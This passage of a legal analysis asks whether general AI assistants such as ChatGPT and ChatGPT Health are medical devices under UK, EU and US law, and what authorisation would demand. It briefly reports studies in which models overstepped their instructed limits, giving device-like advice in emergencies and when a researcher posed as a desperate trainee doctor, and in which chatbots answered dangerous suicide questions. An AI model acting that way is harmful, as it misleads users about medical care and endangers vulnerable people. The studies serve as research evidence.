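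The Court reached a different result in *Snitem* (2017) because the software, which helped doctors to prescribe, had a clearly medical function. It checked a patient's own data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. The Court held that this function was a device even though it never touched the patient's body, but repeated that use in a medical setting is not enough without a specifically medical purpose. It also held that if a program combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical modules are devices. Both rulings interpret the older EU directive on which the UK regulations still rest, so they also matter in Britain.

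The Austrian law firm DORDA reads EU law much more broadly. In *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI*, it argues that a chatbot's status depends on what it does, and that one which suggests diagnoses is a device "regardless of how it is marketed". The firm cites no ruling in support, and its position is hard to reconcile with *Brain Products*. Its warning about disclaimers is sounder, because under Article 2(12) a disclaimer is only one of the manufacturer's statements, and a regulator can compare it with the others.

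Those statements could include remarks by executives as well as advertisements, but it is less clear whether they include a chatbot's own replies. If ChatGPT told someone it could treat her depression, a court might see this as a claim by OpenAI or as a malfunction. *Brain Products* and *Snitem* are of little help on this question because neither case involved a product that could make claims about itself.

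Health law researcher Hannah van Kolfschooten concludes that EU law strictly oversees purpose-built medical chatbots but leaves general-purpose AI in a "regulatory grey area", according to Law for Health and Life, her research group at the University of Amsterdam. Under Article 4 of the EU Medical Device Regulation, a member state can seek to resolve this uncertainty for a specific product by asking the European Commission to rule on whether it is a medical device.

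The EU regulation matters to UK makers because it also applies in Northern Ireland. Many app stores treat the UK as one market, so the MHRA advises that a device sold through them has to satisfy both sets of rules. Its mental health guidance gives one interpretation for both UK and EU law, but its newer guidance on transcription tools covers only Great Britain. The law firm Bristows suggests in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* that the narrower scope may reflect uncertainty about how the EU will interpret its regulation.

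### The US test

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Under a regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, the FDA can prove that intention by showing the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the product. The evidence can be their statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Those circumstances include people using the product, with the maker's knowledge, for a purpose the maker does not advertise. Neither the UK regulations nor the EU regulation contains a comparable provision.

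The US regulation has an exception, but it gives makers of general assistants little protection. If a company already has a lawfully marketed device, the FDA won't infer a new intended use solely because the company knows that health professionals use the device in some other way. General assistants are not authorised as devices, and most of the people asking them about depression are not health professionals. However, the regulation treats a company's knowledge of how its product is used as one piece of evidence among several, and doesn't say that this knowledge alone is enough to turn an ordinary product into a device.

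In 2016, Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device. It excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating a disease. It also excluded software that displays laboratory results, unless the maker intends it to interpret them. Finally, it excluded some software that advises health professionals, if they can check the reasons for the advice.

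The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and decision-support software in January 2026. Moen (2026) quotes the FDA's examples in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, a page from the app company Veisund. A maker can say its product helps people "promote relaxation or manage stress", or even that tracking sleep and exercise "may help living well with anxiety", but a claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" is a medical claim. The difference in wording is small, and a company with good legal advice can avoid making a medical claim without changing its software.

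The decision-support guidance seems much less favorable to chatbots, because the FDA wrote in it that software functions which provide recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Moen concludes that a chatbot performs a device function when it tells a member of the public what disorder they have. This is probably right for a chatbot sold for that purpose. The guidance gives less support for applying that conclusion to general assistants, because it concerns software whose maker intends it to support medical decisions. A product that doesn't qualify for an exclusion is a device only if it meets the definition in section 201(h).

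The FDA has sometimes treated a product as a medical device even though its maker called it a wellness product. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness wearables, about a feature that estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called it a wellness feature, but the FDA answered that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing hypertension. A critic could make the same argument about an assistant that asks about someone's sleep, appetite and hopelessness and then names depression. But WHOOP had built and advertised a feature for one measurement, while an assistant's maker can point out that its software also has unrelated uses, such as planning holidays. The FDA also relaxed its position on such wearables in its 2026 wellness guidance.

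### One assistant under the three laws

Suppose a company sells the same assistant in three versions. The first, a basic version, handles any task and carries a disclaimer that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. The second keeps the disclaimer but adds a health section that reads medical records. The third has no health section, but the company advertises that it eases depression.

| Version | UK | EU | US |
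|---|---|---|---|
| Any task, with a disclaimer | Arguable, but probably not a device. The maker makes no medical claim, though the MHRA also checks actual use. | Nearly settled: not a device. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software. | Arguable, but probably not a device. The FDA can use known use and design as evidence. |
| Health section that reads records | Arguable, and probably a device if it tracks a condition or advises when to seek care. | Arguable. The maker's statements must show a specifically medical purpose. | Arguable. Interpreting results removes one exclusion, but the FDA must still show medical intent. |
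| Advertised as easing depression | Settled: a device. | Settled: a device. | Settled: a device. |

The advertised version is clearly a medical device. Depression is a disease, and easing it is "alleviation" in UK and EU law and "mitigation" in US law. The disclaimer doesn't change this, because the maker's own advertisement contradicts it. The company could probably avoid this classification by changing the slogan to "helps you unwind", even though the assistant would still give the same replies to the same depressed people.

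A regulator may choose not to enforce its requirements for software that legally counts as a device. An older FDA policy on mobile apps covers software that helps people with diagnosed depression or anxiety maintain their coping skills, for example by offering a "skill of the day". The FDA said that such apps may be devices but that it did not intend to enforce the requirements because the risk was low. An assistant that claims to ease depression through open-ended conversation would probably not fit that description.

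For the basic version, the UK and US answers are less certain than the EU one. If a maker makes no medical claims but knows that millions of people ask its chatbot about panic attacks, the chatbot is not a medical device under the wording of the UK regulations, though this is less clear under the MHRA's guidance. In the US, the answer depends on how much weight a court would give to the maker's knowledge of that use.

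### ChatGPT Health

The version with a health section is close to a real product. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records and fitness apps. It said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and offered early access everywhere except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI confirmed people in the UK and EU would have to wait until it had completed additional compliance measures.

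OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to all US adults on 23 July 2026, but it remained blocked in the EU, Switzerland and the UK, Notebookcheck reported. All three were still waiting on 17 November, when Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) described plans for Mac computers and Android phones but gave no date for any other country.

European device law may well be one reason for the delay, but it is probably not the only one. This absence is therefore not necessarily an admission that ChatGPT Health is a medical device under European law. European data protection law also has strict rules for health data, which would apply even if the product were not a device. And European device law can't explain why the July launch covered only the US, when in January OpenAI had offered early access to people in countries such as Canada and Australia.

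OpenAI treats the health feature as a different legal problem from ordinary ChatGPT, which people in the UK and EU can still ask about their symptoms or test results. That distinction makes sense under current law. The MHRA's 2023 statement protects a general model whose developer makes no medical claims, but it is harder to argue that a section called Health, which draws on a person's diagnoses and medication, serves only general purposes.

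OpenAI's own description includes several things on the MHRA's list of clinical tasks. The company says ChatGPT can keep track of what has changed in a person's health, which resembles monitoring. It also says its models are getting better at recognising when someone may need professional care. Physicians had already advised OpenAI on how urgently ChatGPT should tell people to see a clinician. This is close to triage, which the MHRA lists under diagnosis. The MHRA's test also requires a clinical condition, and the records meet this requirement because they show which diseases a person has.

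Suppose someone connects her medical record, which lists depression and an antidepressant, to ChatGPT Health and asks why she is sleeping badly. An answer that takes both into account goes beyond general advice about sleep. It resembles the MHRA's example of a stress product for people with epilepsy, where addressing a mild symptom counts as a medical purpose because the users have a diagnosed disease. The comparison is imperfect because the epilepsy product's maker designed it for those users, while OpenAI offers Health to everyone.

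OpenAI can reply that its examples are mostly about understanding information, such as explaining a lab result or preparing someone for an appointment, and that a doctor then makes the decision. Its head of health products, Ashley Alexander, described ChatGPT Health this way to reporters when OpenAI opened it to all US adults, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. She also said that "not everyone has access to quality care", which suggests that some people will use it when they have no doctor to ask. The MHRA exempts software that only gives reference information to clinicians, but it does so because clinicians rely on their own medical knowledge, which most patients can't do.

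On balance, the MHRA would have good grounds to treat ChatGPT Health as a device. The case is weaker under EU law, because OpenAI's disclaimer is fairly consistent with its other statements, and the manufacturer's intention carries weight under *Brain Products*. Under *Snitem*, however, software that checks a particular patient's data can have a medical function even if it only produces information, which helps a regulator on that point.

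In the US, regulation depends mainly on whether the FDA is willing to act. The day before ChatGPT Health launched, then-FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would limit its regulation of wearables and of software that supports healthy lifestyles. He has also said people should promote ChatGPT, but cautioned about major safety concerns, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*. The American Medical Association has since urged Congress to make the FDA explain which health AI products it counts as devices.

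ChatGPT's health functions became harder to separate from the rest of the product in July, when OpenAI stopped confining connected records to the separate health space. In *Snitem*, the Court could separate the function that checked prescriptions from the rest of the program. If ChatGPT considers a user's dietary restriction when it recommends a restaurant and their antidepressant when it discusses sleep, a regulator has no obvious module to separate. In the July announcement, OpenAI also left out the sentence about diagnosis and treatment, though it still said that ChatGPT does not replace professional care. The omission proves little, since a company can state its product's purpose elsewhere.

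### Whether known use can override a disclaimer

Some scholars argue that these products are already medical devices, despite their disclaimers. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile make this argument about ChatGPT Health under US law in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026). They start from the FDA's power to consider a product's design and known use as well as its promotional materials. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and people will predictably use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and cost of seeing a doctor. Martin and Peile argue that if the product lacks guardrails to stop them, that lack is an intentional part of its design. They conclude that its intended use includes diagnosis.

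The text of 21 CFR 801.4 supports the argument about known use, but inferring intent from missing guardrails is weaker. A company may leave a use unblocked because it wants people to use the product that way, because blocking it would also block harmless questions, or because it can't block it reliably. Only the first reason shows an intention to diagnose. If a missing guardrail were enough to show intent, the maker of a spreadsheet would intend every calculation a patient could do with it.

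Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues similarly argued in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (*Nature Medicine*, 2023) that device law covers chatbots used in patient care and that the chatbots of the time were too unreliable to win approval. Their argument is persuasive for a chatbot that a company or hospital provides for care. It needs more support to apply to a general assistant that patients choose for themselves, because under UK and EU law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its manufacturer intended it to do.

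In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether the output of GPT-4 and Llama-3 would meet the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a device. They gave the models the criteria, instructed them to stay within them, and described a series of patients. The models complied on preventive care, but in medical emergencies all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's were the kind of support that the FDA treats as a device. When the researchers posed as a desperate trainee doctor, the models also broke the criteria on preventive care.

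Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. A chatbot can also fail the test easily in emergencies, because the FDA regards time-critical advice as a sign of a device. One that tells a bystander to give aspirin for a suspected heart attack would fail, though a first-aid leaflet might offer the same advice. Still, the study shows that a maker can't rely on instructions alone to keep a model to its stated purpose.

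Regulators and courts differ on whether this proves a medical purpose. In the US, the output is evidence about design, and the evidence is stronger if the maker knows about the output and doesn't change it. Under *Brain Products*, the output alone probably doesn't prove a medical purpose. The MHRA's position is between the two. It expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, but it doesn't treat unintended output as a new purpose. It can also do little to hold the maker of a general assistant to that expectation, because it can enforce design requirements only once the product is a device.

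Makers can reply that knowing about a use is different from intending it. This argument is strong in the EU and on the wording of the UK regulations, where the maker's statements determine the intended purpose. It is weaker under the MHRA's mental health guidance and weakest in the US, where the rules explicitly treat known use as evidence of intent.

Even in the US, known use is limited as evidence of a maker's intent. In *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980), a federal appeals court considered whether the FDA had to regulate cigarettes as drugs because people smoked them for nicotine's effects. The court held that, without any claims by the maker, consumers' behaviour could establish intent only if people used the product almost exclusively in the relevant way. ChatGPT falls far short of that threshold. By OpenAI's figures, roughly three in ten of its weekly users ask about health,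 and many of them ask about diet or insurance. The original ChatGPT Health came much closer, since people went to that space to discuss their health. The argument from known use therefore fits a separate health product better than the assistant as a whole.

Makers can also repeat their objection that a rule based on known use would cover search engines and textbooks, since Google has known for decades that people look up their symptoms. In the UK and EU, the rule would not cover books or simple search, because software that only stores or finds information does not do enough with data to be a device. An assistant does more, because it composes an answer for the person asking. But search engines now write answers too, so the rule would cover them. Regulators might accept that, but they would need to assess a product that most of the population uses.

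The US definition has no such general test of functionality, so the objection is stronger there. Martin and Peile answer that chatbots, unlike sites such as WebMD, tailor their output to a person's own records. This is a good reason to worry more about ChatGPT Health than about a website. It applies much less to an ordinary chat in which someone mentions feeling low, because the chatbot may know almost nothing else about them.

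Free speech is a further obstacle in the US. The Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and sharing information is speech under the First Amendment. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a drug salesman who had promoted a lawful drug for an unapproved use. A company could argue that its assistant's explanation of panic disorder deserves at least as much protection, and that the FDA can't require a licence to give it.

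The First Amendment would probably make it difficult for the FDA to control what a general assistant may tell an adult about depression, but it would give little protection to a company that advertised the assistant as a treatment. US courts generally allow someone's words to be used as evidence of intent, so the FDA can rely on an advertisement to show that a product is a device. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined to treat it as speech at an early stage. UK and EU law also protect free expression, but they leave much more room for health regulation.

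The argument that a chatbot is a medical device because of its known use and design is therefore strongest in the US, where the wording of the test supports it, though precedent and free speech law limit it. The argument has some force in the UK because of the MHRA's guidance, but little in the EU unless a maker's own statements suggest a medical purpose. In all three, it is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ChatGPT.

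Even if critics win the argument in the US, it might change nothing. Martin and Peile write that the FDA "should be obligated" to act against ChatGPT Health. But in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), when prisoners on death row asked the courts to make the FDA act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If the FDA chooses not to regulate general assistants, critics will probably have to persuade Congress.

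## What authorisation would require of a general assistant

If a regulator decided that ChatGPT was a medical device, OpenAI would need a risk class, clinical evidence, a quality system and approval for significant changes, just as the maker of an app for panic attacks does. These requirements fit ChatGPT poorly because it has many uses, can answer the same question differently each time, and gets a new model every few months. A company that builds its assistant on someone else's foundation model also doesn't control the model, which is the most important part of its product.

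### Risk class

In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts software in Class IIa if it gives information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The software moves up to Class IIb if such a decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. If several rules apply, the strictest one counts. An assistant that advises people with suicidal thoughts would therefore probably be in Class III, the same class as artificial heart valves, even if nearly all its health conversations were about minor problems such as sore throats and bad sleep.

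Rule 22 could lead to the same class. It covers therapeutic devices whose own diagnosis largely determines the treatment. The EU's guidance on medical software, MDCG 2019-11, gives the example of cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to diagnostic feedback. A chatbot that asks about someone's mood, identifies depression and chooses exercises for it does much the same. The European Commission proposed loosening Rule 11 in December 2025, but a product that could contribute to a death is unlikely to benefit much.

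Great Britain still uses the classes of the older EU directive, which had no specific rule for software. Software that itself makes a diagnosis is usually in Class IIa, and most other software is in Class I. The same assistant could therefore be in Class III in Dublin and Class I in London, where OpenAI would certify its own compliance. The MHRA plans to replace these rules with stricter ones.

In the US, a device's class depends largely on whether a similar device already exists. The FDA clears most moderate-risk (Class II) devices through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of device falls into Class III by default and needs full premarket approval, unless the FDA agrees through the De Novo route that specific controls would manage the risks.

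The nearest existing device type is computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, which is in Class II. These products are prescribed for use alongside a clinician's care. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, counts four psychiatric software treatments that the FDA has cleared since 2024. The most recent treats symptoms of schizophrenia, and none uses generative AI. An assistant that anyone can open at any time is not equivalent to these products, so OpenAI would need De Novo classification or full approval.

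All of these systems classify a product by its intended purpose, so OpenAI would first have to state one more specific than "helps with anything", which a regulator could not classify. US law partly solves this problem because the FDA regulates only the device functions of a product that has several functions, though it may consider how the others affect them. It could assess how ChatGPT responds to depression but not how it plans holidays. However, the same model does both, and a conversation about a cancelled holiday can turn to depression within a few messages.

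### Clinical evidence and the 2025 advisory committee

The FDA held its fullest public discussion of evidence for AI therapy on 6 November 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, considered generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools. The committee's advice is still a good guide to what the maker of a general assistant would have to prove if the assistant were regulated as a medical device.

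The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the committee considered, a prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who are not in therapy. Members wanted a clinician to examine patients first, since substance use or a metabolic condition can contribute to the same symptoms. They also wanted the clinician to agree a plan with patients in case they got worse. The analysis would have to account for missed cases and adverse events. Members doubted that a waiting list was a good comparison group, which counts against the Therabot trial because it used one.

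The FDA then asked about versions with fewer safeguards. In one, people with a diagnosis could buy the chatbot over the counter. In the next, the chatbot itself would diagnose depression. In the last, it would diagnose and treat several conditions "related to sadness" in people who had not seen a clinician, which is close to how some people already use ChatGPT.

The committee was more comfortable with devices that treat mild symptoms than with those that treat moderate or severe depression. It asked for long, high-quality trials by independent investigators, and said these might have to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement. It also thought a built-in check that the user has a diagnosis would help. For anyone aged 21 or under, it wanted products developed for each age group and large trials led by specialists.

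A general assistant would struggle to meet these expectations. It often can't tell whether a user has a diagnosis or how old they are. Users may also have any condition, but a trial has to focus on a particular one, so trials in depression, panic disorder and insomnia would provide no evidence about mania. The results may also describe a product that no longer exists. By the time Kuta and colleagues published their 2026 trial of ChatGPT, OpenAI had replaced the model they tested.

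Larger trials could not settle the safety of a general assistant before sale either, because no feasible trial would reliably detect rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 people in the group using the chatbot. That harm would still affect 10,000 people in a product with a billion users.

Members of the public who spoke at the meeting disagreed about whether to extend device law. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a charity for young people with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. William Agnew and Desmond Ong, who study language models, described unsafe replies from general-purpose chatbots and asked for stronger oversight. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot called Ash, answered that existing FDA rules deal with the main risks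 of low-risk wellness products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the line between wellness tools and devices flawed, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Hull is right about many users of a wellness app, but Zuckerman's objection is harder to answer for a product that anyone can use.

The FDA has authorised no generative AI device for mental health since the meeting. Moen checked the agency's list of AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among its 1,614 entries. GAO also found none in November.

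Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device for any other use. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that it had not. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product by UpDoc in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. The two accounts may differ only over whether this product counts as generative AI. Its design would be hard to copy in a general assistant, because fixed protocols don't exist for every problem people bring to ChatGPT.

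The FDA's TEMPO pilot, which covers depression and anxiety among other conditions, lets selected companies collect real-world data without authorisation by exempting them from premarket requirements. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent, MedTech Dive reports. But patients must use TEMPO devices alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment, so the pilot doesn't fit an assistant that people use on their own.

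### Quality systems and updates

A device manufacturer also needs a quality system, usually one that follows the international standard ISO 13485. The company lists what the product must do and what could go wrong, designs a control for each hazard, and records the tests that show the controls work. The maker of an app with 12 fixed breathing exercises can do this for the whole product. OpenAI can list "encourages self-harm" as a hazard, but it can't list every conversation that might lead to such a reply, and training the model makes the reply less likely but doesn't rule it out.

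EU law requires software devices to have "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". A general assistant could perhaps meet this requirement by giving suicidal users appropriate help at a specified rate, such as 99.9% of the time, rather than every time. The regulator would then have to state how many failures it accepts. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds and 1.5 million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, a 0.1% failure rate would mean that about 1,500 people get inappropriate replies each week. Human services also fail some callers, but no regulator has had to specify such a number in an approval.

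A manufacturer must also control its suppliers, which is difficult if another company provides the foundation model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google largely avoid this problem because each makes both the model and the assistant. A small company that builds a wellness app on OpenAI's API doesn't know exactly what data OpenAI trained the model on, and can't stop OpenAI from retiring the model.

In the US, a manufacturer also needs a new clearance before updating a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days of review time and a De Novo request within 150 days. Researchers tested GPT-5.3 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 a few months later, so OpenAI could have been waiting for a decision on one model when the next was ready.

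The FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and can then make them without returning to the agency. This works well for scanner software that the manufacturer retrains on new images. But replacing a foundation model can change every reply at once, in ways nobody can describe beforehand. A plan broad enough to allow this would have to permit any model that passes the tests, so the FDA would in effect be approving the tests rather than the product.

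### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA has started to consider something close to that. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* introduces a 30-page discussion paper that the FDA's device centre published on 18 August 2026. The paper is not draft or final guidance and proposes no policy change. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The agency asked the public 26 questions and took comments until 19 October.

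Formal rules may be years away. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance only years later. It adds that the FDA's new discussion paper doesn't explain which AI functions count as devices. The FDA's paper therefore can't settle whether ChatGPT is a device, but it does suggest how the agency might assess ChatGPT if it were one.

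#### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a product on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts. The lowest level is information that doesn't push the user towards a decision, such as a heart risk score. Next come advice to do something specific, actions the software takes under a clinician's supervision, and actions it takes on its own. The second scale measures how much harm a wrong answer could cause if someone relied on it. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, although both are only information. These examples are the paper's, as reported by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised.

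The FDA would judge the output by what it does, not by how the maker labels it. A firm recommendation is still a recommendation if it includes "talk to your doctor." The agency would also assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into advice. Functions for patients may rank as higher risk than functions for clinicians because patients are less able to spot a mistake, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

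The table applies the two scales to a pair of things that general assistants already do. The FDA has not classified either of them.

| Function | How independently it acts | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a breathing exercise | Low. It describes a technique and leaves the choice to the user. | Limited. The user usually loses a few minutes. |
| Responding to suicidal intent | Medium. It tells the user to ring a crisis line or go to hospital now. | Severe. The user may die. |

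The breathing exercise would need little evidence and the response to suicidal intent a great deal, but neither position is fixed. If someone describes a racing heart and chest pain, and the assistant assumes panic and suggests slow breathing, the same exercise could have severe consequences by delaying treatment for a heart attack. The response to suicidal intent can also move along the other scale. ChatGPT can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in distress, which is an action the software takes without a clinician.

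The FDA would count unnecessary escalation as a harm, so sending everyone with dark thoughts to hospital wouldn't be safe either. This is sensible, because a person who mentions a passing thought of death and gets a list of emergency numbers may not mention it again.

The two scales work for single functions, but a general assistant has thousands, and the user decides which to use next. The FDA's most workable choice seems to be assessing a short list of high-risk functions, such as responses to suicidal intent, psychosis and mania. Requiring evidence for the riskiest function alone would miss problems elsewhere, and nobody could supply evidence for every function.

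#### Testing competence

The FDA suggests modelling the evidence required before sale on how doctors qualify. Medical schools and licensing boards test doctors' knowledge, supervise them with real patients and keep some check on them afterwards, rather than testing them on every patient they might meet. Similarly, the FDA would first run a large set of benchmark tests on the device, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions.

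Innolitics lists ten areas for the benchmarks. Several match weaknesses that researchers have found in general assistants: how quickly the device recognises danger as a conversation develops, whether it drifts during long chats, whether it expresses uncertainty, and whether it asks follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion. Refusing too often and giving in to emotional manipulation would both count as failures.

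The confirmation stage has five options. A company could run the device on past patients' questions, run it alongside real care with its answers hidden, have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or run a prospective study. Riskier functions would require more demanding options, and not every device would need a prospective study.

Two details would make these tests stricter than much of the published research. The FDA wants to test the final product as users meet it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". This matters because Cantor and colleagues found that chatbots gave direct answers to dangerous suicide questions far more often through APIs than on public websites. The FDA also wants whoever scores the answers, even an AI model, to be independent of both the device maker and the model developer. The comparison by Liao and colleagues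 would not have qualified, because it used GPT-5.4 to score GPT-5.5, a model from the same developer.

The comparison with doctors has limits. Passing an exam helps predict how a doctor will treat patients because the people who pass have a lot else in common, including years of supervised practice. A model can pass the same exam without that experience, and members of the public may still do badly when they consult it, as they did in the Oxford study. The FDA also acknowledges that a model may have seen the questions in a public benchmark during training. Tests with actors and hidden trials provide better evidence, but they take longer, and a company would have to repeat at least some of them for each new model.

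Deciding what score is good enough is also hard. The FDA suggests comparing a device's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how that would fit with legal liability for harm. Comparison with clinicians may also be wrong for a general assistant, since some users would otherwise talk to nobody.

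#### Monitoring instead of certainty

The FDA's most consequential question in the paper is whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the manufacturer monitored the device closely afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for changes in performance.

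Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a trial before sale tests one version of a product while monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy whose clients would save money, but its argument is sound for rare harms, which trials of a practical size would miss anyway. By contrast, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen told the 2025 committee meeting that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He wanted it to examine changes in a model's behaviour before approval. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up with products that change constantly.

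Reviewing samples would also have limited value. Explicit signs of suicidal planning are so rare that clinicians reading a random sample would spend nearly all their time on conversations about things like recipes and homework. Software would have to select the conversations for them, and it would miss some users in distress. The clinicians would also be reading strangers' most private messages. Monitoring seems a reasonable substitute for some evidence on rare harms, but not for tests of how the product responds to an obvious crisis, because a company can run those before release at little cost.

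For products built on another company's model, the FDA suggests that the model's developer submit a confidential file describing the model's training data, known failures in healthcare and planned updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. Submission would be voluntary, and a developer such as OpenAI would be describing its model's failures so that other companies could sell medical products. The FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

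### What the comments disputed

The paper drew more than 500 comments, whose advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, the professional body for regulatory specialists. One dispute is about how much risk to presume. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include foundation model companies, accepts the two scales but asks the FDA not to treat a function as riskier simply because a patient uses it. For example, the Chamber argues that a tool that prepares someone for a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a dose today. The distinction is fair, but it assumes that the person will have an appointment.

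The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it implies that a device has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of particular tasks under a defined intended use. Such tests would suit a therapy app but be less useful for a general assistant, whose users don't keep to a defined task. The Chamber warns that sharp lines between risk categories would encourage manufacturers to design products around the lines instead of the risks.

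People also disagree about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Groups representing doctors and hospitals told the FDA that developers should answer for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Usually no doctor is involved when someone uses a general assistant, so responsibility must fall on the developer or the user.

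People already disagreed about monitoring when the FDA asked about it separately. MedTech Dive reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposed universal requirements and called for an approach based on risk and existing quality systems. Some critics think the debate is too narrow. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient told the same outlet he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

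The FDA may also need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for monitoring devices after sale, although its ideas for testing them before sale appear to fit existing processes, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*. For devices that need full approval, the law already requires the FDA to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the evidence of effectiveness needed beforehand. It is less clear that the agency could base a whole system on that provision, or apply it to devices that take easier routes to market.

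Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the US, the states license doctors, and federal law limits the FDA's interference in how they practise. That protection covers human practitioners, so it probably wouldn't stop the FDA from regulating software. But the more closely the FDA's test resembles a medical licence, the more easily a state or a company could argue that the FDA is doing the states' job.

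### Staged authorisation in the UK

The UK has gone further towards a policy. The doctor-chaired National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% disagreed that current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to want change, so the figure is weak evidence of wider opinion. The main criticism, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, was that the rules suit devices that don't change.

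In recommendations published on 10 September 2026, the Commission proposed that the MHRA introduce staged authorisations, which the government's announcement, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, compares to learner drivers' L-plates. A new AI product would start under restrictions and closer supervision, and be allowed wider use as evidence accumulated. The Commission also recommended continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and easy public access to information about devices, including incidents, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, but this does not by itself change the law.

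Staged authorisation addresses the main weakness of trials by limiting how many people a product can harm while regulators learn about it. It suits a new therapy chatbot that one NHS service could try with a few hundred patients. Ordinary ChatGPT is unsuitable because a large part of the population already uses it, so the MHRA would have to make OpenAI withdraw or restrict it first.

ChatGPT Health is a better candidate for staged authorisation because OpenAI has not yet released it in the UK. The MHRA could, for example, allow it first for adults without a history of serious mental illness, and review its performance before extending access. OpenAI would have to accept that the product was a medical device. The MHRA can stage an authorisation only for a product that needs one, so the Commission's central idea would not cover an assistant whose maker successfully denies that it has a medical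 purpose. Stronger enforcement powers wouldn't change that unless Parliament also changed the definition of a device.

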